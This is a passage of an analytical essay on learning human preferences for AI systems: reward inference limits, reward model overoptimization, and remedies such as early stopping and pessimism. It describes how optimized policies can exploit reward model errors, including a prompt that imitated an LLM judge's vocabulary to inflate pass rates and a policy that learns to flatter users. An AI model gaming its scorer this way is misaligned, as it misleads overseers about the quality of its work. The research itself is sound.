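The quantity on the left is the *free energy*, and the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. The first term on the right measures how badly u fits the records, and the second measures complexity. Only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the best contribute much to the integral, and their share of the prior shrinks as n^(−λ). If a model has d weights and all of them matter, each must lie within about 1/√n of its best value, so the share shrinks as n^(−d/2) and λ is d/2. If many weights can change without affecting the predictions, λ is smaller.

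Now compare a simple solution with a more accurate but more complex one. The simple solution is more probable as long as

n / ln n < (difference in λ) / (difference in loss)

Suppose the simple solution's loss is higher by 0.001 and its λ is lower by 50. The right-hand side is then 50,000, and the simple solution remains preferred until n is about 670,000.

| Records | Cost of the worse fit (0.001 · n) | Saving in complexity (50 · ln n) | Log-odds for the simple solution |
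|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 345 | +344 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 541 | +491 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 576 | +476 |
| 670,000 | 670 | 671 | about 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 691 | −309 |

Up to 50,000 records, adding data makes the less accurate solution *more* probable. At 100,000 records, the size of a typical preference dataset, the odds still favour it by e^476 to 1. A developer who tracked the odds up to that point would see almost no sign that they will eventually reverse.

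A difference in loss of only 0.001 can reflect a large error on a rare topic. A reward model would have this difference if it were perfect except on one topic, making up just under 1% of the comparisons, where people choose the cautious answer 73% of the time and the model predicts 50%. If the topic were ten times rarer, the learner would favor the simple solution until about 7.9 million comparisons. Such a learner therefore acquires rare exceptions last, however much they matter to the people concerned.

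*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to human values. Suppose a developer has written a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, and the behaviour they describe is the single best fit to the training data. The developer would get that behaviour with unlimited data, but may get a simplification of it when data are limited. This is because values involve many contingent rules, edge cases and fine moral distinctions, and a heuristic that agrees with them on most training examples needs fewer effective parameters. The paper adds that compressing a finished model to run on a phone again trades accuracy for simplicity.

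The evidence for this mechanism is stronger than the evidence that it causes harm. The formula describes Bayesian learning, but developers train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step and need not end at the most probable setting. To connect the two, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Liam Carroll and colleagues on small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The networks had to continue a series of points generated by a linear rule. During training they first approached a general method for any such rule, with a low estimated λ, and later moved to a solution with a higher λ that memorized the rules in the training set. The formula predicts this order if training steps are treated like records. Here the simpler solution generalized, so a preference for simplicity helped. In an assistant, that preference could help or harm,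 depending on whether the simple solution is also the wanted one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues offer a proof of concept for the harmful case but do not estimate λ for any real reward model.

When two solutions have exactly the same loss, the first term of the formula cancels, and the odds in favour of the simpler one grow as n⁵⁰ if its λ is lower by 50. The odds between the two best settings stay fixed, but the simpler solution gains because the data rule out more of the complex solution's neighbours. More records of the same kind therefore strengthen the case for the solution the prior favours, whether or not it is right.

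### One behaviour, every possible reward

Different accounts of what a person wants can predict all the same choices. Suppose Mara's choices fit the trade-off rule, which treats an hour as costing her £10. She may value her time at £10 an hour, or she may value it at £20 an hour but always imagine that journeys take half as long as they do. She books the same trains either way. If the app could save her two hours for an extra £30, it should refuse in the first case and pay in the second.

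Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's actual policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p makes (p, R) compatible with π, so the policy alone cannot rule out any reward function. The one-line proof uses the planner that returns π for every reward function.

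In this theorem, the learner already knows π perfectly. It can predict what the person would do in every situation, including situations that never arise, so further observation adds nothing. Observing behaviour also cannot distinguish between rewards that differ only by an added constant or a positive multiple, but this ambiguity is milder because the best action is the same either way. If a person always acts optimally, observing her in enough different environments determines her rewards apart from these differences, but if she may be irrational, no set of environments is enough.

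An app that must act in this state of ignorance may do very badly. Its regret under a reward function is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy the app follows. Let D be the largest regret any policy can have under any reward function, and suppose policy π′ has regret D under R. The app's regret under R is the gap between the best policy's value and its own. Its regret under −R is at least the gap between its own value and that of π′, both measured under R, since changing the sign reverses every comparison. The two gaps add up to D, so the app's regret is at least D/2 under one of the two reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. If the fast train is worth 1 to Mara and the slow one −1, or the other way round, D is 2. An app that tosses a coin has an average regret of 1 in both cases, and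 no policy can guarantee less.

### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

Theorems of this kind usually stop applying once the learner favours simple hypotheses. For example, the no-free-lunch theorem for learning requires a person's preferences to be as random as coin tosses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that produces both, the measure behind Solomonoff's bound. They then construct three *degenerate* pairs that are all compatible with π but useless or worse.

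| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Mara | What an app maximizing the reward would book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She acts from habit and wants nothing | Anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | She wants to do exactly what she does | Whatever she would have booked, mistakes included |
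| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | She always does what she least wants | Whatever she would have turned down |

All three degenerate pairs are nearly as short as the shortest compatible pair. Suppose the shortest pair is a million bits long. Running its planner on its reward function yields π, and a few further instructions turn π into any pair in the table. If those steps take 200 bits, no degenerate pair needs more than 1,000,200 bits.

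The argument holds only if the reasonable pair, the one people would recognize as a fair account of Mara, is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the influence seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, and some subjects in a study by Slovic and Tversky changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that all this information has to be added to what π contains.

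The conjecture is the weak point of the argument. A reasonable pair is complex, but so is human behaviour. The shortest program for Mara's behaviour may well compute it from what she wants and how she errs, as the shortest description of the planets' paths uses the law of gravity. In that case the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer than the reasonable one, and a strict simplicity prior would give them less weight. The paper's evidence is that nobody has found a short way to get from behaviour to preferences. This is suggestive, as the paper says, but it is not a proof.

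The problem of the *sign-reversed* reward does not depend on the conjecture. For any pair (p, R), let −p be the planner that does with a reward function what p would do with its negative. Then (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R), and describing it takes only two extra minus signs. In a programming language where "maximize" and "minimize" are equally short, it may take nothing extra. If the minus signs add ten bits to the description, the prior favours the original pair by about 1,000 to 1, but this ratio comes from the choice of language, and observing more behaviour never changes it. If R is the person's true reward function, −R is the worst one an app could maximize.

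Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the degenerate pairs nearly as simple as before. Limiting only the planner's complexity, or only the reward function's, doesn't exclude them either, since each pair has one trivial half. Requiring both halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not mixtures of them.

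Physicists face a similar ambiguity but can ignore it. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay on the theorem, describes a rival to general relativity in which invisible angels push every particle exactly where Einstein's equations say it will go. Both theories give the same predictions, so no observation could favour one over the other, and an engineer can use either. Preferences are different because someone intends to maximize them. A commenter on the essay gives the example of a person who drinks coffee every morning and never takes heroin. One account is that she would like to give up coffee but cannot wake up without it. Another is that she would want heroin if she tried it, and abstains by mistake. Both accounts can fit everything she does, but an AI system that acted on the second would do something terrible.

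### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Developers of assistants avoid most of this by assuming a planner, such as the Bradley–Terry model, before they see any data. Suppose a developer reversed the model's formula, so that people tend to choose what they like less, and also changed the sign of every reward. Every possible dataset would have the same probability as before, so no number of comparisons could show which version was right. Developers use the original because they already know that people mostly choose what they prefer.

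Armstrong and Mindermann call such knowledge a *normative assumption*, meaning a belief, not deducible from behaviour alone, about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions would let a learner infer the rest from data.

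Its example is a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and must decide whether to call or fold against Bob. Only four tens would beat her, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and judge from his manner that he has the tens. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. An observer who looked inside Alice's decision process could settle the matter by finding out whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above one half or below it. But the observer must already know which part of the process represents that estimate, and for a human brain that is another assumption.

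A less invasive option is to ask people. If Mara tells the app that she booked the fourteen-hour journey by mistake, the app can treat her statement as a label on her planner and stop inferring that she enjoys long journeys. Her statement is also behaviour, so a learner with no assumptions could explain it away like the rest. But taking people broadly at their word is a modest assumption, and it rules out the sign-reversed reward. It is less useful for finer questions, because people report their values differently depending on the order of the questions and overlook many of their own biases.

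The right assumption also depends on why developers ask annotators for their preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to more cases than the designers could handle. They may provide evidence about some independent fact, moral or otherwise. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide what the system should do. Suppose most annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. The developer should model this preference as an error if the annotators are providing evidence about accuracy, but may have to respect it if they have the authority to decide. Coyne observes that developers rarely state which role they have in mind, and it can't be inferred from the comparisons alone.

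### What decisions under uncertainty reveal

Some normative assumptions are strong enough to yield a sample size. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers an emergency room doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat an ill one incurs a loss of 1 − c, with c between 0 and 1. The learner must infer c, which expresses how the doctor weighs the two mistakes.

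If the patient is ill with probability q, the expected loss is (1 − q)c with treatment and q(1 − c) without it, so treatment is at least as good when q ≥ c. A doctor who treats patients at a probability of 0.21 and sends them home at 0.19 therefore has a c of about 0.2. If every test were perfect, q would always be 0 or 1, and all doctors would make the same decisions whatever their c. A doctor's decisions in clear cases can show that she is competent, but not how much weight she gives each kind of mistake.

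Let p_c be the density of cases around the threshold, so that a case falls within ε above c with probability at least p_c · ε, and likewise below. The estimate can be off by more than ε only if all m observed cases miss one of these two intervals, which has a probability of at most 2e^(−m·p_c·ε). To bring this below δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c · ε)

decisions. With 95% confidence, that gives the following numbers.

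| Density of cases near the threshold | To find c within 0.05 | To find c within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all probabilities equally common) | 74 | 369 |
| 0.1 | 738 | 3,689 |
| 0.01 | 7,378 | 36,889 |
| 0 (no uncertain cases) | No number is enough | No number is enough |

No method can improve on these numbers by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For the last row, Laidlaw and Russell prove that for any ε below ¼, any sample size and any method, there is a value of c for which the method's estimate is off by ε or more at least half the time.

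The doctor does not have to be perfectly rational. She may look only at blood pressure and heart rate, and make the best decisions she can from those. If the learner knows this, the same formula applies, with the threshold now on the probability given those two measurements. If the learner doesn't know which measurements she uses, the number of decisions it needs grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and also grows with the VC dimension of the rules she might be following. This case also requires a further technical condition. If the learner knows only that her decisions are close to optimal, even unlimited data leave c undetermined.

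The theorem does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because it assumes things that behaviour alone cannot establish. It requires c to lie between 0 and 1, which means that the doctor would rather be right than wrong and so excludes the sign-reversed reward. It also assumes that both she and the learner know the true probabilities. Without the second assumption, a doctor who starts treating at a true probability of 0.2 may have a c of 0.2, or she may have a c of 0.4 and believe every risk to be twice what it is, just as Mara may misjudge her travelling time. To distinguish these possibilities, the learner needs evidence about her beliefs, such as her written estimates of the risk. Where a developer can obtain that evidence, a few hundred or a few thousand decisions in uncertain cases are enough to estimate c, which no amount of data could determine without such cases.

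### Human text as a prior

When Armstrong and Mindermann wrote their paper, a programmer would have had to supply normative assumptions by hand. Today's reward models start from language models trained on an enormous amount of text in which people say what they want, excuse their lapses and criticize each other's choices. Some argue that this training supplies the missing assumptions, while others still dispute this, saying that it supplies some assumptions but not necessarily the right ones.

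The first side can point to how few labels such models need. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, trained reward models with none. Their algorithm gives a pretrained model a set of unlabelled statements, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and searches for the true-or-false labels that maximize

α · Σᵢ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labels) − (number of contradictions)

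where α is a constant. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels express a single concept it already has. The second term penalizes labels that cannot all be true, such as A being better than B and B being better than A. Starting from eight random labels, the algorithm adds or revises one at a time.

On a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, a classifier trained on the resulting labels matched the majority view of four people more often than one trained on individual crowdworkers' labels. On tests of truthfulness and mathematical correctness, training on the resulting labels worked as well as training on the correct ones. The researchers thought this too good to be true, so they repeated the experiment on a copy of the data with the labels removed, and one of them reproduced it independently with different code. They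 then labelled 5,000 comparisons in this way, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well on average as a version trained with production-quality human labels. It did better on conversation and safety and worse on mathematics and programming.

Reversing every label in a set of comparisons would leave the number of contradictions unchanged. The pretrained model's understanding of words like "helpful", which it acquired from human writing, must therefore be what rules out the reversed labels. In this case, that writing determines the sign of the reward, which neither behaviour nor simplicity could settle.

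Two studies extend the evidence to values. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) used the same algorithm to label 4,000 examples from a collection of social norms. A reward model trained on those labels judged new cases with 71.3–75.4% accuracy, close to that of one trained on human labels. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans which of two life stories they would prefer to live. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model can achieve this by always choosing the story most people prefer. If 70% of people prefer the same story in every pair, two random people agree 58% of the time, while a model that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a random person 70% of the time. The result is therefore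 little evidence of how well the model captures any individual's taste.

Wen and colleagues demonstrate that limit with a task they designed to be impossible. They imagined someone who likes any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. Without labels, it did no better than chance. With labels, it could learn the rule quickly. If the prior gives the sun rule a probability of one in a million and the person never errs, the weighted union bound guarantees an error below 5%, with 95% confidence, after about 340 labelled pairs. Labels can therefore teach a model an unusual taste even when the prior makes it improbable, and pretraining reduces the number of labels needed for common tastes by making them probable from the start.

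The other side of the dispute points out how much the prior depends on which company's language model is used. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the models on the same comparisons. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward models and 27 positively worded questions, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. On 27 negatively worded questions, such as what the worst thing ever is, the pattern reversed. The underlying language models showed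 the same difference before anyone had trained them on preferences, and it tended to be larger in larger models.

They then trained their own reward models to see how many comparisons it takes to remove the difference. The gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed during the first third of training on 77,000 comparisons, then stopped narrowing. In a separate series of runs on up to 106,000 comparisons, the two became close after roughly 100,000. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. A pair that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons differed strikingly, though that group's method deliberately preserves much of the original language model. These tests used single words and found medium-sized differences, so they don't show that the models would disagree about most real answers. But ordinary preference data may contain little about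 love and freedom, and the scores come from the prior where the comparisons provide no evidence.

The prior also changes with the choice of text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying how much of the text described AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about misbehaving AI raised it. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. A developer can improve a prior by choosing the text, but the result undermines the idea that a large enough body of text contains one set of human values that every model will learn.

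On balance, pretraining supplies much of what Armstrong and Mindermann said was missing, without refuting them. Their theorem concerns a learner with only behaviour and a preference for simplicity, and a developer who trusts a language model's use of "want" and "mistake" has added an assumption. That assumption is sound for coarse questions, such as whether people like help or harm, but it is hardest to check where people's words and actions conflict. Suppose travellers write that they hate slow trains and regret every one they take, but keep booking them to save £10. A reward model that relies on their writing will treat the bookings as lapses, while one fitted to the bookings alone will treat them as preferences. Both can predict the next booking equally well, but they would lead the app to buy different tickets.

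## Optimizing a reward model learned from limited data

An app that buys Mara's tickets chooses the journey with the highest estimated reward. Suppose ten journeys are worth the same to her, and each estimate is independently either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. Each estimate is unbiased because its error averages zero. But the app will choose an overestimated journey unless all ten estimates are too low, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. On average, the chosen journey is worth 0.998 less than its estimate.

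Three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described this effect in auctions for oil leases in 1971, and it became known as the winner's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces it from there to management research, where Smith and Winkler named it the optimizer's curse in 2006, and then to the training of policies on fitted models. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) adds that the effect puts accurate bidders at a disadvantage. If ten people bid for the same item and one of them knows its exact value, that person wins only when the other nine guess too low, or about once in 500 auctions.

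Options usually differ in true value as well. Suppose true rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Error then accounts for half the variance of the scores and, on average, half of any high score.

| Options searched | Highest score | Its true reward | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

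The overestimate and the true reward both grow with the search. The app could correct its expectations by halving every score, and the same journey would still rank first. In this case, the curse leads a developer to overestimate how good the chosen option is, but doesn't make it a bad choice.

Errors do more damage when a developer tests changes one at a time and keeps those that seem to help. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives an example in which a change lowers the true reward by e, and the test has a standard error of e. The change passes 16% of the time. When it passes, its measured effect is too high by 1.53e on average, so the developer records a gain of about half of e even though the true reward has fallen by e.

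A wider search lowers the true reward only if the errors are worst where the scores are highest. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs such a case. A model predicts that an outcome improves linearly as the amount of a treatment rises from 0 to 1. The past data cover that range evenly, and the model can fit them arbitrarily closely. But it recommends the maximum amount, where the true outcome is zero. Randomly assigning treatments and testing on held-out data do not help, because the model is wrong only in a small region, which contains little of the past data but always contains the optimizer's choice.

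### True reward rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models, the *proxies*, on 90,000 of them. They then optimized against each proxy using reinforcement learning and *best-of-n*, which draws n responses from the starting policy and returns the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000.

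With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In best-of-n, the reward at first grows in proportion to d, the square root of the divergence. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that d, or four times the divergence. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

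Gao and colleagues attribute α partly to errors like those in the table above and β mostly to responses unlike those in the training data. Errors of the first kind cannot explain the fall, because with them the true reward always rises along with the score. If longer answers were always better in the data, the proxy may give higher scores to longer answers without limit, and the policy will eventually produce answers too long for anyone to want to read.

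More comparisons helped only above a threshold of about 2,000, below which proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference, but training four times on the same ones had no effect. Above the threshold, the constants improved with more data, but too irregularly for the researchers to find a formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods have the same problem, even without a separate reward model, and that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits them.

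### The gain that M comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a formula for the amount of data. They treat training as a problem of selection. There is a large stock of possible responses, each with a true reward that is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompts to come. (Henrik Marklund and colleagues used a similar model to study catastrophic outcomes of optimization.) The starting policy picks a relevant response without regard to reward, so it earns μ on average. A trained policy may use the comparisons, but its divergence from the starting policy must not exceed K. Its gain, meaning its average reward minus μ, then satisfies

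gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain twice, once by the divergence and once by the data. For the divergence, it uses a general inequality: the average of any function f under a policy π is at most KL(π ‖ π₀) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under π₀. Take f = t(R − μ), where R is the reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Since π₀ ignores rewards, R is normally distributed under it, and the average of e^f is at most e^(t²σ²/2). Dividing by t gives

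gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This explains the square root that Gao and colleagues found.

For the data, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The expected reward of a response that nobody compared is μ, whatever the labels are, so choosing one gains nothing. The gain is therefore at most the average of Z, where Z is the amount by which the highest reward among the relevant compared responses exceeds μ, or zero if none does. The quantity e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(Rᵢ − μ)) over the relevant compared responses. On average there are at most 2pM of these responses, so the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2). Since the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponential, taking logarithms and dividing by t gives the same expression as before, with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K. The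 same choice of t completes the proof.

| Comparisons | Ceiling if p = 1 | Ceiling if p = 0.001 | Divergence beyond which the ceiling stops rising (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.8σ | 1.3σ | 7.1 |
| 100,000 | 4.9σ | 3.3σ | 12.2 |
| 300,000 | 5.2σ | 3.6σ | 13.3 |
| 1 trillion | 7.5σ | 6.5σ | 28.3 |

With p = 1, five hundred times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by only 37%, and doubling it from 3.8σ takes about a trillion comparisons. Even perfect labels would not raise the ceiling, because it depends on how many responses anyone has looked at.

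A policy can come fairly close to the ceiling if the developer picks about √(2M) responses and has annotators compare every pair, which uses all M comparisons and yields a complete ranking. For 300,000 comparisons, this gives 774 responses, the best of which is about 3.2σ above the mean. For large M and K, this procedure's gain is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the developer can rank responses by their share of wins, and the loss from noise vanishes as M grows.

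Aouad and colleagues conclude that the divergence budget should grow like ln(pM), because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization. Their theorem does not establish the risk of overoptimization. The proxy in their proof is the average reward of each response given all the labels, which already includes the kind of correction made above by halving the scores. Its score equals the true reward on average even after selection, so extra divergence in their model neither raises nor lowers the true reward. The fall in true reward has to come from reward models that lack this property.

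The assumption of independent rewards is also hard to reconcile with how reward models work. Under this assumption, a comparison gives no information about any response outside it. Real reward models are useful because responses share features. If the reward depended only on length, for example, a few thousand comparisons could reveal the best length. A policy could then pick the best of a billion responses that no one had compared, and the ceiling would not apply. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylized measure of how well comparisons generalize from one prompt to another, but nobody has a way to measure it for a real dataset.

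The formula therefore has to be tested on real reward models. The researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its labels. They took 1,000 prompts that people had typed into Arena, drew 600 responses to each from one language model, and paired the responses to get 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, tried best-of-n for values of n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward for each proxy. They also tried *tilting*, which multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that rises exponentially with its score. The resulting distribution is what training with a KL penalty would ideally produce.

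To see how the peak depends on M, they fitted a straight line to the peak against each of four functions of M. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the peak that each fit accounts for.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √ln M | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
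| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

For the noisy runs, they drew each label from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The fits became looser, but the peak still grew about as slowly with M.

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They barely distinguish √ln M from ln M, and ln M fits slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The choice between them would matter little to a developer. At 30 million comparisons, a hundred times the largest dataset in the experiment, √ln M predicts a further rise equal to 59% of the rise over the whole experiment, and ln M predicts 74%.

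The agreement supports the theory less than it appears to. Choosing the best of 8,192 responses gives a divergence of 8.0 nats, which limits the gain to 4.0σ. If p were 1, the data would stop being the tighter limit at about 1,500 comparisons, but the peak kept rising up to 300,000. A p below about 0.005 would remove the conflict, but so would a different explanation, such as proxies that gradually learn more features. The gold rewards were not normally distributed in the four prompts the researchers examined, which supports the formula's robustness but again not its derivation. All the labels came from a model. Noise drawn from a formula imitates annotators' random errors but not a taste for flattery that most of them share. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to later work.

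### Coverage and new comparisons

The number of comparisons matters less if few of them include the kinds of responses the trained policy will give. Suppose one response in 1,000 from the starting policy asks the user a clarifying question, and the best policy would ask half the time. Of 100,000 pairs drawn from the starting policy, only about 200 will contain one response that asks and one that doesn't. If the two kinds of response are equally good, these pairs give an estimate of the value of asking with a standard error of 0.14. If the starting policy asked 10% of the time, there would be about 18,000 such pairs and the standard error would be 0.015.

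*Coverage* measures this. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, describe responses by numerical features and compare how much the features vary under two policies. The coverage coefficient C is the smallest number such that no combination of features varies more than C times as much under the best policy as under the policy that produced the data. In the example, the variance is 0.25 under the best policy and 0.001 under the starting policy, so C is about 250. A high C means poor coverage. (Connectivity, by contrast, depends on which pairs people compared and on the hypothesis class.)

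Kim and colleagues prove that no method can overcome poor coverage when it learns from a fixed dataset. Let C be the worst coverage coefficient of any starting policy within a distance R of the best policy. Any method that learns from n pairs drawn from the starting policy will, in some cases, have an expected error in the policy's parameters at least proportional to √(C/n). Guaranteeing an expected error of at most ε therefore requires a number of pairs at least proportional to C/ε².

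Collecting new comparisons from the current policy changes the calculation. In each round, the developer draws pairs of responses from the latest policy, has them labelled and retrains with DPO. A first batch of roughly C comparisons is enough to move the policy closer to the best one. The new policy produces the formerly rare responses more often, so the next batch is more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per round until the size of the batches limits it. The total is then proportional to the larger of R²/ε² and C · ln(R/ε), up to logarithmic factors. With C = 1,000 and R = 4, and leaving out all constants, the two formulas give these numbers:

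| Error ε | Fixed dataset | New comparisons each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 3,700 |
| 0.03 | 1.1 million | 18,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 million | 160,000 |

The columns omit large constants, so they show how the number of comparisons needed grows in each case but can't be used to decide how many to collect. Poor coverage multiplies the total number needed in a fixed dataset, whereas when new comparisons are collected, it mainly adds to the number needed at the start. This is a reason to prefer comparisons of responses from the current family of models, as Lambert reports practitioners do. In experiments on language models, Kim and colleagues also found that DPO did better with new comparisons than with a fixed dataset.

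The first round can still require many comparisons. If the starting policy asks a clarifying question once in a million responses, the first batch will probably contain none. Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from a distribution computed in advance to spread the comparisons over all the features. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons required no longer depends on C. But the calculation has to cover every prompt, and the developer needs a way to produce responses that the policy would almost never give.

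New comparisons also leave some errors in place. Gao and colleagues estimate that covering a distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd ln k to the final reward if the constants stay the same across rounds. This reduces the damage from unfamiliar responses, which β represents, but not the noise in α. Kim and colleagues' theorem assumes that annotators choose according to the true rewards. If they don't, the policy converges just as fast to whatever their choices imply.

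### Stopping early

When new comparisons are too expensive, a developer can limit how far the policy moves. The formula of Aouad and colleagues suggests a limit of about 12 nats for 100,000 comparisons if p is 1, and 2.3 nats more for each tenfold increase in comparisons. A smaller p lowers the limit. Nobody knows p, so the developer has to find the right limit by testing. For best-of-n, *Whether or Where?* (2026) validates a rule of this kind that uses held-out cases to set the number of candidates.

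However, divergence is a crude measure of danger. A policy that always gives one particular response has a divergence of ln(1/q), where q is the starting policy's probability of giving that response. A limit of 12.2 nats therefore lets the policy always give any response that the starting policy gave once in 200,000 times, including the one the reward model overrates most. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a small change can concentrate on a scoring error close to the starting point, while a large one may go where the scores are accurate. One of its examples comes from a system in which a language model judged how well explanations matched its own. A revised prompt that imitated the judge's vocabulary raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at finding defects.

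The improvement from a given divergence budget also depends on the optimization method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning required far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. In their experiments, a KL penalty acted like early stopping, in that it changed how far the policy moved but did not raise the gold reward at a given divergence. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

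### Pessimism

A more selective remedy is to trust a score less when less data supports it. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows why an accurate reward estimate may not be enough without this remedy. Its example has four possible responses and two features that affect the reward, which we can think of as flattery and a summary. Flattery lowers the true reward by 1, and a summary raises it by 0.1.

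| Response | True reward | Comparisons it appears in |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery and a summary | −0.9 | n − 1 |
| Flattery only | −1 | n |
| Neither | 0 | 1 |
| Summary only | 0.1 | 0 |

All but one of the n comparisons are between the two flattering responses. Since both contain flattery, these comparisons only provide information about the value of a summary. The remaining comparison is between the response with only flattery and the plain response. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the annotator prefers flattery with probability 0.27. If that happens, maximum likelihood gives flattery a positive weight, and the policy that maximizes the estimated reward flatters every user, which gives a true reward 1 lower than the best response. The chance of this stays at 27% as n grows, even though the estimation error averaged over the recorded comparisons goes to zero.

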